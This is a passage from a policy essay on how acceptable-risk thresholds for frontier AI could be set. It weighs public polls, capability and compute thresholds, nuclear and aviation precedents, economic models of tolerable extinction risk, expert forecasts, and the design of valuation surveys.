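Alice and Ben would accept the same risk but answer differently, because Alice thinks AI is more dangerous. Alice and Dev both support a pause, although Alice would accept 100,000 times as much risk as Dev. The poll would find unanimous support whether everyone in a country was like Alice or like Dev. A finding of 48% is therefore compatible with almost any typical risk tolerance, and surveying more people would not narrow the range.

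Real answers also depend on other things. Ben might support a pause to protect jobs. Carla might oppose one, despite finding the risk unacceptable, because she expects companies in other countries to keep developing AI. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in SARA 2025, 23% of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. People with little trust in these companies or their leaders might want outside control of AI at any level of risk.

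Rising support for a pause can't show that the public has become less tolerant of risk either. A frightening incident could raise Ben's estimate of the risk from 5% to 15%, and he would then support a pause even though his tolerance hadn't changed.

The attention people give to AI also doesn't show how much risk they would accept. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. One voter in four held the first view without ranking AI in the top two. "Don't care" stretches that result, because each voter could choose only two issues, and someone who chose the cost of living and health care has not said that extinction is acceptable. They may expect it to come much later, or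 think their vote can't affect it.

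## How AI risk thresholds are set and where tolerance enters

A regulator can't tell from support for a pause how much risk the public would accept, but companies still have to decide whether to release new AI systems. With each release, they accept some risk on behalf of everyone it could harm, even if nobody quantifies that risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a release that adds 0.01% to the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. A risk threshold would determine in advance whether that is too much. AI companies did not appear to have clear limits of this kind in 2024, and the limits that companies and lawmakers have adopted are mostly based on something other than risk.

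### Computing power, capabilities and risk

The table shows the three main types of threshold. The examples in the last two rows are invented.

| Type | What it measures | Example | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Calculations used to train a model | 10^25 operations, in the EU AI Act | Picking out models for closer checks |
| Capability | What a model can do | Can guide a novice through making a biological weapon | Triggering extra safeguards or a pause |
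| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | At most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a million people | Deciding whether the safeguards are enough |

Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Capabilities are more closely related, but the harm they cause also depends on how many people want to misuse them and how well society has prepared. People ultimately care about risk, but estimates of it are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

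Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over a million people. Analysts estimate that 20 groups a year would attempt one, and that a model able to guide a novice through every step would raise each group's chance of success by 9 in 100,000. The model would add about 0.18% to the yearly risk, 18 times the limit. The ability to guide a novice therefore becomes a capability threshold, and companies may not release a model with that ability unless it has safeguards. If safeguards kept 99% of the groups from getting help, the added risk would fall to 0.0018%, well within the limit. Companies then only have to test whether a model has the ability and whether the safeguards work. Tolerance enters through the limit of 1 in 10,000, and if the limit were one in a million, the same safeguards would not be good enough.

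In practice, few companies seem to start from a risk limit. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks that used capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development. OpenAI's 2023 framework called its limits "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues point out that it defined them by what a model can do, without a probability of harm.

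The law mostly uses the other two types as well. The EU AI Act uses computing power to identify models that may pose "systemic risk", and an American executive order, since rescinded, did something similar with a limit ten times as high. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) describes how companies can show that they meet the Act's requirements for such models. Companies that sign the Code must define tiers for each systemic risk in terms of capabilities. They may add risk estimates to these tiers but don't have to. If they cannot determine that the risks are acceptable, they must reduce those risks before going ahead with developing, selling or using the model. They must also leave a safety margin, partly because tests may miss some of what a model can do.

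These rules contain no number for acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose the level themselves but must fix their criteria in advance, so they can't relax them just before a release. A company that accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe and one that accepts at most a one-in-a-million chance could both follow the Code, as long as each justified its criteria.

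The Code does make companies estimate the probability and severity of harm. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, this goes beyond the usual practice of comparing test results with capability thresholds. But companies can give the estimate as a word such as "moderate" or "critical", and "moderate" is no easier to compare with a limit here than in the opinion polls.

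### What experts want from thresholds

Schuett and colleagues, working with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), asked experts how AI risk thresholds should work. They invited 379 people in autumn 2024, and 166 from government, business, universities and civil society took part. Participants rated up to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The survey did not measure how much risk the experts themselves would accept or how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

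| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| There should be risk thresholds | 1.07 |
| There should be "red lines", capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards | 1.01 |
| There should be computing-power thresholds | 0.28 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, affected people and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
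| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

The experts liked risk thresholds almost as much as capability thresholds, but were evenly divided or undecided on whether a company that exceeds one should be barred from releasing its system (0.00). They agreed much more strongly that the company should examine the system further (1.49). This fits their worry that reliable methods for estimating risk don't exist (1.23). They preferred several thresholds, with one above which risk is unacceptable and another below which no further safeguards are needed.

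People from the private sector were less supportive of basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, averaging −0.08 compared with 0.70 for everyone else. The private-sector averages that Schuett and colleagues report are all multiples of one-twelfth, so this group may have had only 12 people, too few to represent the industry.

The experts wanted input from academics (1.43) more than from the public (0.66). Some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a better reason to have specialists estimate likelihood than to have them set tolerance, since someone can know how a model works without knowing how much risk other people should bear.

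The experts gave similar, lukewarm support to three ways of choosing the level of a risk threshold: expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about a fourth, people's preferences (−0.02), which here meant the risks people take in everyday activities such as driving. None of the four options was to ask people what risk they would accept, so the result is little evidence for or against using tolerance surveys.

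The OECD also held a public consultation, but only 45 people took part. Eleven of them recommended the paper by Koessler and colleagues, which suggests that the participants were specialists. Twelve participants stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds and eight stressed public consultation. One objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

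### How other industries got their numbers

The British nuclear industry has two limits for the yearly risk of death, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. If the risk is between them, a plant's operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.

A hypothetical plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 50,000, which is in the middle band. Over 40 years, the plant would kill 0.8 people on average, and a new safety system that halves the risk would save 0.4 lives. If the regulator values a life at £2 million, the system is worth £800,000. The operator would have to install it even if it cost £1 million, because an operator may refuse only when the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. At £100 million, the operator could probably refuse. Critics complain that the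 rule is too vague to show where between those prices the obligation ends.

Koessler and colleagues looked at how regulators in several industries chose their risk limits. Some reviewed risks that people already take, such as driving. American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. Most regulators appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many limit an individual's yearly risk of death to 1 in a million.

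Limits on accidents that kill many people at once vary much more. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. This 100,000-fold gap is more likely due to differences between the activities, and between the officials who wrote the rules, than to differences in what the British and Swiss public would tolerate.

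Shipping is one of the few industries where regulators did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. They divided airline revenue, as a measure of aviation's benefit to society, by the number of deaths aviation causes, and applied the same ratio to ships. For AI, this method would leave out benefits that revenue doesn't measure, such as basic scientific discoveries.

Public opinion influenced these numbers mostly indirectly. Regulators who compare a risk with that of driving are using Chauncey Starr's method, which assumes that people approve of the risks they live with. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted the public on its safety goals in 1983, but people who respond to a consultation aren't a random sample. Koessler and colleagues mention no regulator that based its limit on a survey of the risk people say they would accept. Aviation and nuclear power therefore provide precedents for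 numerical limits, but not for basing them on tolerance surveys.

### Deriving the limit from assumed preferences

Economists have tried to calculate how much AI risk is worth taking without asking anyone. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of using advanced AI makes people richer but carries a chance of extinction. It is worth continuing for as long as:

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

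Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, which is about six times the roughly $40,000 a person consumes each year. If AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, the highest yearly risk worth taking is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%. By this calculation, society should go ahead at a yearly risk of 1% and stop immediately at 2%.

A year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so the acceptable risk falls over time. At a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people. With a risk aversion of 1, it takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times as rich and humanity has run a 33% risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, it takes four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%.

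The acceptable risk also depends on whose preferences count. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would initially accept a yearly risk of 4%, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept 0.8%. A single limit would be too strict for the first person and too lax for the second.

Jones's second model treats extinction as a single gamble at the moment society adopts AI. If AI kills everyone, welfare is zero, so:

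highest tolerable risk = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI that turns out safe)

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner use the same condition in *The Economics of p(doom)*. The table gives each paper's highest tolerable extinction risk when AI raises growth to 10% a year.

| Risk aversion | Jones | Jones, if AI also doubles life expectancy to 200 years | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|---|
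| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 20% |
| 1.5 | – | – | 0.18% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.00085% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | – |

Longer lives raise the tolerable risk so much because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. At a risk aversion of 2 or more, even unlimited wealth adds only a limited amount to a person's welfare, but a second century of life adds nearly as much as the first if people care about the future as much as the present. In that case, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%. By the same arithmetic, extending lifespans from 80 years to 100 would justify a 20% risk. Yet half of the respondents in SARA 2025 refused a 1% risk in exchange for twenty extra years and a solution to climate change.

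Jones mentions one possible reason for such a gap. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's risk is the same. Many people consider the chance of extinction worse, so they would accept less risk than the model implies.

At a risk aversion of 2, the two papers differ by a factor of nearly 6,000. They use somewhat different discount rates, but most of the gap comes from where they set the level of consumption at which being alive is no better than being dead. In Jones's model, this level is one-seventh of what Americans consume today, or about $5,700 a year. Growiec and Prettner set it at subsistence, and their results imply that they put today's consumption about 47,000 times higher. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would then be less than a dollar a year. People in their model are already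 so close to the highest possible welfare that growth would barely benefit them, so hardly any risk is worth taking.

Neither assumption is comfortable. Billions of people live on less than $5,700 a year, and Jones's version implies that they would be better off dead. The version by Growiec and Prettner implies that a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, which nobody's behaviour supports. (They also describe one result, for a risk aversion of 1.5 and growth of 30%, as 0.0028%, but their table and formula give 0.28%.)

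The tolerable risk also depends on how much weight future generations are given. If AI brings unlimited wealth at once and risk aversion is 2, giving them more weight lowers the tolerable risk in Jones's model from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction then counts as a larger loss. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the same change raises the tolerable risk from 30% to 91%, because all those generations would live longer. Heavy discounting of the future can also lead to odd results. In one of Growiec and Prettner's cases, developing an AI that is certain to end humanity would be justified as long as extinction came at least 196 years later.

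These models avoid the problem of question wording, but somebody has to choose the inputs, and reasonable choices produce limits from under 0.001% to over 50%. The models are more useful for showing which views would justify a given tolerance. For example, an official who would accept a 5% risk of extinction for faster growth can see roughly what views about money and death that requires. Growiec and Prettner warn that the decision may fall to a few political leaders or company heads, whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to risk.

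### The estimate to compare with the limit

A risk threshold is only useful if someone can estimate the risk. There are no past AI catastrophes to base estimates on, so they come mostly from experts, whose answers depend on how the question is asked, just as the public's do. In two studies published in 2026, experts estimated how likely a catastrophe is, but neither study measured how much risk people would accept.

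| | Saeri and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 272 experts, over three rounds | A panel of experts, with superforecasters and the public for comparison |
| Catastrophe | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm on a similar scale to things like democracy | More than 10% of people dying within five years, because of AI |
| Assumption | No new safeguards against AI risks | Slow or rapid AI progress until 2030 |
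| Average reported | Mean | Median |
| Probability by 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid |

The study by Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The highest probability was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical, affordable safeguards in place, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. Adding the probabilities would exaggerate the total because the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under two of them.

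In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe killing 10% of humanity at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 1% and 2% if it is slow. Such a catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people, about 800 times the number of deaths in the Delphi definition. When the institute counted any event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050. A government that set its limit at a 10% chance of "catastrophe" by 2050 could therefore find AI safe enough or far too dangerous, depending on which of the institute's definitions it used.

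A definition of catastrophe that mixes deaths and money also makes experts' probabilities hard to compare. Jones's figures imply a value of about $10 million for an American life, which makes a million deaths equivalent to $10 trillion, or 100 times the financial loss that counts as a catastrophe in the Delphi study. An expert who pictured a stock-market crash and one who pictured a pandemic could both give a probability of 10% and mean very different risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their severity levels may not match across types of harm. They also describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold.

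The study's publicity treated 10% more like a limit. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" under most established risk-management frameworks. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), co-author Neil Thompson makes the same point about nuclear power and aviation.

Whether Thompson's comparison holds depends on the type of limit. A 10% risk over five years is about 2.1% a year. If the catastrophe killed a million of the world's 8 billion people, the average person's yearly risk of dying in it would be about 1 in 380,000. Under the British nuclear limits, that falls in the middle band, where a risk isn't unacceptable but operators must reduce it if they reasonably can. Under limits on accidents with many deaths, the AI risk would be unacceptable. British rules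 on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people, and the AI catastrophe would be about 200 times as likely and kill 1,000 times as many. Thompson's comparison therefore holds for disasters that kill many people at once, which seem the better parallel, but it wouldn't apply to a catastrophe that only cost money.

Both studies also estimated the risk from AI as a whole, while a company has to decide about one model at a time. If a country accepted a total risk of 1% over ten years and expected 50 major releases, it could allow each release a risk of about 0.02%. American rocket regulators, who have had to do a similar calculation, once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gases and blast, then later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.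 With AI, nobody knows how many models there will be, or how much risk each one adds to the risk from models its competitors have already released.

The company that wants to release a model would probably estimate its risk. The experts in the OECD survey strongly agreed (1.44) that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a risk into steps and having different people assess each one. For a biological attack, the steps could be having the idea, acquiring the pathogen, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. This makes it harder for one person to steer the result, but a slight optimism shared by all the assessors still compounds. If each of the five gives their step a 50% chance of success, the estimated chance of a successful attack is 3.1%. If each says 35%, the estimate drops to 0.5%, and a model that would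 have failed a 1% limit passes it.

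## Whether answers that depend on wording can set a threshold

Aviation and nuclear regulators do not appear to have taken their limits from surveys of the risk people say they would accept, and there is a serious argument that AI regulators shouldn't either:

1. Equivalent ways of asking about a risk lead people to accept different amounts of it.
2. So people do not bring a tolerance to the survey. They construct one when asked, out of whatever the question gives them.
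3. A survey therefore has no existing number to find.
4. Whoever writes the question decides what people construct their answer from, and so in effect chooses the threshold.

The idea of constructed preferences comes from psychology. Slovic's 1995 article *The Construction of Preference* reviewed a quarter-century of experiments in which people contradicted themselves when the method of asking changed. In a 2006 book of the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people must sometimes build their preferences on the spot from "whatever cues are available".

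In one of the experiments, gamblers on the floor of a Las Vegas casino compared a fairly safe bet (an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, otherwise losing 24) with a long shot (a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, otherwise losing 5). Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little, whereas people choosing between bets pay more attention to the chance of winning.

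### Whether people have a number in mind

The AI risk people say they would accept probably depends on how the question is asked, though this is untested. In road safety research that Slovic describes, 67% of people choosing between two programmes picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Likewise, people might seem much more cautious about AI in a survey that asks them to choose between a safer and a richer future than in one that asks them to fill in the highest risk they would accept.

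People may have a tolerance for risk before anyone asks about it, even if their answers depend on the wording. Similarly, a bathroom scale may give different readings on carpet and on tiles even though the person's weight hasn't changed. Some evidence supports this view. In a 1990 study that Slovic co-wrote, only 10% of preference reversals came from people whose preferences were circular. Nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot, which suggests a problem with asking people for prices. Slovic warns, however, against assuming that asking them to choose reveals their true preferences. Reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets where people repeated their decisions, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision but returned to their earlier level within a week in one experiment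 and within 15 minutes in another.

These findings are less reassuring about AI, because nobody can practise on extinction and learn from the results. People can have a stable baseline for everyday preferences without having one for choosing between a 1 in 10,000 risk and a 1 in 10 million risk. Slovic's claim is about important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, and this choice fits that description well. The clearest exception is people who refuse any chance of human extinction, because their threshold is already zero before they see the survey. Some respondents probably have an existing tolerance, while others form one while answering the questions.

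The person writing a question can shift the answers but can't choose them freely, so the last step of the argument is overstated. In the anchoring experiments, answers moved by roughly a third to a half of the distance between the stated numbers. How much this restricts the question writer depends on how wide a range the answers can move across. If tolerances moved as far as the public's likelihood estimates did after the switch from percentages to odds with examples, the writer could get almost any limit that regulators now use.

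The psychologists who developed the idea of constructed preferences still thought surveys could be useful. Slovic quotes a 1993 paper he wrote with Gregory and Lichtenstein, which says survey designers should work as architects, "not as archaeologists" uncovering existing values. On this view, a survey should take people through the considerations one by one, so that they reach a value they can defend.

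### What surveys can contribute anyway

People's comparisons may be more stable than the levels they name. In the experiments on coherent arbitrariness, an irrelevant number changed what students would pay for wine but rarely changed which bottle they valued more. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993), written for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, describes a similar pattern in market research, where surveys about new products predict relative demand better than absolute demand.

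The panel proposed that experts fix the value of preventing a few standard oil spills and that the public then say whether preventing a new spill was worth more or less than preventing a standard one. For AI, officials could set limits for some reference disasters, such as a reactor accident or a dam failure, and ask the public whether the limit for AI should be stricter. Officials would still set the level, and the public's answers would be used only to compare AI with the reference disasters.

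Comparisons can be unreliable too, as the casino bets show. Slovic describes another experiment in which 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer.

A separate reply is that people exposed to a risk have a claim to be asked about it, even if their answers depend on wording. Slovic discusses the philosopher MacLean's work on medical consent, where the same difficulty arises because the way a doctor describes an operation helps to form the patient's wishes. MacLean concluded that the usual model, in which the doctor informs and the patient decides, can't be defended as it stands, and that the remedy was a longer and more interactive conversation rather than leaving the decision to the doctor. The claim to be asked is stronger for AI, because nobody could opt out of a global catastrophe the way a patient can refuse an operation.

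The public's claim to be asked how much catastrophic AI risk it would accept doesn't make the median answer the right limit. If officials allowed risk up to that median, as many as half the public could face more risk than they said they would accept.

Defenders of surveys can also point out that the alternatives rest on chosen assumptions. Economic models give tolerable risks from under 0.001% to over 50%, and the experts in the OECD survey had no clear favourite among the ways of setting a level. But weaknesses in the alternatives don't make surveys reliable. Economists also publish their assumptions, so a critic can change one and recalculate, while the effect of a question's wording is unknown until someone tests a second version.

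### Three thresholds and two risk estimates

Uncertainty about a threshold matters only if it changes a decision. Suppose differently worded surveys produced three limits for the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100: 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 30 million. The strictest is the risk of a single flight spread over 74 years, or about 1 in 2.2 billion a year. The table divides two likelihood estimates from the 2022 tournament by each limit: the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the experts' median of 3%.

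| Limit until 2100 | Estimate of 0.38% | Estimate of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.38 times the limit | 3 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 38 times | 300 times |
| 1 in 30 million | 114,000 times | 900,000 times |

The 3% estimate is above every limit, so an official who trusts it can conclude that development should not continue unchanged, whichever limit is right. An official who trusts the 0.38% estimate would first need to know which limit is right, because that risk is below the loosest limit and above the others.

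The limit matters more once the question is how much safety to demand:

| May development continue? | Limit of 1 in 100 | Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Limit of 1 in 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no new safeguards | Yes at 0.38%, no at 3% | No | No |
| With safeguards that cut the risk to a tenth | Yes | No | No |
| With safeguards that cut the risk to a thousandth | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last two rows, the decision depends only on the limit and is the same whichever forecasters are right, although their estimates differ almost eightfold. These are therefore the decisions that a question's author could influence.

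Some policies make sense whichever limit is chosen. Applying any of the limits requires an estimate of the risk, so companies should have to publish theirs. A cheap safeguard that lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives on average, so it would be worthwhile even if the risk were already within the limit.

Wording can change a decision when some versions of the question give a tolerance above the estimated risk and others give one below it. This could easily happen. In SARA 2025, about half of Australians did not refuse a 1% risk that came with very large benefits. If another offer produced a median tolerance of 5%, even the conclusion from the 3% estimate would no longer hold under every wording. The conclusion also has to hold when the question about likelihood is reworded. In the odds format, the public's median likelihood estimate was 1 in 30 million,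 which equals the strictest of the three limits and is far below the other two.

### Limits too small to check

A very strict limit may be impossible to enforce, because the assessment is more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That number assumes that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is a sound argument, the full probability is:

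P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the true risk about a thousand times the reported one and accounts for nearly all of it. Uncertainty can also make a risk smaller than reported, but a risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion.

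A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. They also describe a particle collider in New York State that ran for five years before anyone noticed a gap in its safety argument. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction.

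The same formula can be applied to a safety case for an AI system. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be the experts' 3% if it were flawed, then the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of about 1 in 33,000. The system could meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, but its risk would be about 900 times a limit of 1 in 30 million, however small a risk the company reported.

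Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments. If two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, both would fail in only one case in a million, which brings the risk down to 1 in 33 million, just inside the strictest limit. Physicists did something like this for the Large Hadron Collider, with three successive arguments that black holes created there would not destroy the Earth. Two arguments about an AI system could fail together, because they would often rely on the same tests or on the same assumption that the system behaves in use as it did in testing.

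The size of the stakes, meanwhile, is a reason for stricter limits. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) uses the title phrase to mean that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights and treats that rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, with a crew of seven, though the agency's engineers thought the real risk was nearer 1 in 100. If the limit had to fall in strict proportion to the number of deaths, NASA's target would become roughly 1 in 114 trillion for 8 billion people, which no safety case could demonstrate.

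These arguments are compatible if a tiny probability is enough to make a risk worth investigating but not enough to forbid the activity that creates it. Most of Price's article is about when to take a risk seriously, but its aviation comparison is about how much risk is acceptable.

Critics reply that such a principle would forbid almost anything, since somebody can always allege a big enough disaster. Price calls this a reasonable point and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But Price thinks the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities that people claim are "very far from tiny". That is a good answer for risks of 0.38% or 3%, but it would not help a regulator who had to apply a limit of 1 in 30 million to a system with an estimated risk of one in a million.

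Ord and colleagues' answer does not depend on the estimates being high. Nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so it seems just as likely that not dropping it would, and the two possibilities cancel out. They don't cancel out for AI, because people can describe how it might cause a catastrophe. But rejecting AI also has risks, such as a pandemic it could have helped stop, and a limit based only on the risks of going ahead leaves those out.

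### The rules for valuation surveys

American officials faced a similar problem after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil off Alaska in March 1989. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, recounts that a survey funded by the state put the amount Americans would pay to avoid another such spill at about $3 billion, whereas another study put the loss from cancelled recreation at $4 million. Exxon then held a conference to present research it had sponsored, which concluded that such surveys were unreliable. The government asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to judge. The panel's 1993 rules for valuation surveys translate fairly easily to AI:

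| Rule | Possible version for acceptable AI risk |
|---|---|
| Interview a random sample, preferably face to face | Don't rely on volunteers from an online panel |
| Ask for a vote on a specific proposal | "Would you vote to allow this system at a 0.01% risk?" |
| Offer a "no answer" option and ask people why they voted as they did | Separate people who reject the risk from those who doubt the benefit |
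| Remind people of substitutes | Mention slower or safer ways to get the same benefit |
| When in doubt, use the design that gives a lower value | Use the wording that gives a lower tolerance |
| Check that answers respond to the size of the damage | Ask separate groups about 10 million deaths and about extinction |
| Publish the exact wording and order of the questions | The same |
| If possible, have both sides approve the design in advance | Have AI companies and their critics agree on the questions |

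The panel put the burden of proof on the survey's designers. It concluded that surveys following the rules could be reliable enough to serve as the "starting point" for a court's assessment of damages. It also concluded that no automatic formula could correct answers for the effects of wording. Advance approval is the most direct response to the sceptic, because no party then writes the question alone.

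The panel's rule about voting is harder to defend now. Yes-or-no questions gave higher values than open questions, probably because of anchoring, whereas the panel had expected open questions to give erratic and inflated answers.

### What later tests found

Much of the later dispute was about whether people consider how much they are getting. In a well-known study, shoppers would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil as to save 200,000. Carson defends the shoppers by noting that they were also told the birds were "much less than 1%" of the population in one case and about 2% in the other, a difference that an ecologist might also have considered small. When another researcher compared 1% of the population with 10%, people offered considerably more for the larger share. Carson also counted 30 comparisons in which separate groups gave different values for different amounts.

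A detectable difference can still be too small. Whitehead's *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation* treats the plausibility of a difference separately from its statistical significance. In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) found only three studies in which they could judge the size of the response, and considered it inadequate in all three. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), who had run one of those studies, replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that the critics had misinterpreted it.

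Valuation surveys do better when researchers can compare them with behaviour. Carson and colleagues collected 616 comparisons between survey values and values inferred from behaviour, such as how far people travelled to fish. On average, the survey values were 89% of the inferred ones. The few surveys that closely copied the wording of a real ballot also predicted the vote well. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, read the same two decades of research and called the method hopeless, because respondents are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". Carson led the economic part of the government's Exxon Valdez assessment, and Hausman edited the volume from Exxon's conference.

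Carson concedes that respondents often understand low-probability risks poorly, and for AI this matters more than the dispute. Researchers cannot use elections or fishing trips to test whether someone who says they would accept a 0.01% risk of extinction really would.

### Reporting a range and showing small risks

The simplest remedy is to ask several versions of the question and publish all the results. This shows officials whether their decision depends on the wording, though it doesn't remove any bias. Averaging the results would hide that dependence and add another arbitrary choice, which average to use. The ordinary average of 1 in 100 and 1 in 30 million is about 1 in 200, while the geometric mean, which treats the numbers as ratios, is about 1 in 55,000.

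Visual aids have better experimental support. In *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) asked people what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Without a picture, the amounts did not depend on the size of the reduction. With any of three pictures, people offered more for a bigger reduction. With two of them, a logarithmic scale and an array of 25,000 dots, the amounts were consistent with being proportional to the reduction, as economic theory predicts. The dots would not help with the smallest limits, because showing 1 in 30 million would take 1,200 such arrays. A logarithmic scale, where each step is ten times the last, can show risks that small.

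A risk ladder places familiar hazards, such as lightning and car accidents, on a scale of this kind. The numbers on the ladder may anchor respondents' answers, though, as the lowest numbers on the Forecasting Research Institute's list may have done. Survey designers could measure this effect by giving some respondents a ladder that stops at one in a million and others one that stops at one in a billion.

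### Returning contradictions to respondents

Researchers can also show people where their answers conflict and let them decide what to change. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about retirement investments, presenting some choices twice with different descriptions. When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers showed the student both and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. The student could then change one answer, both or neither.

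Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, inconsistent pairs fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%. To check whether students were changing answers just because they were asked, the researchers also questioned them about consistent pairs. Students revised 46% of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of the consistent ones. Reconsidering removed much of the random variation in their choices without clearly making them more or less cautious on average.

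In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow. Many who then broke a rule revised their choices to fit it. But people may keep some violations on purpose because they consider them rational, a possibility that *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) discusses. In the Cornell study, students kept breaking one rule, which says that a choice should not depend on outcomes that could have happened but didn't.

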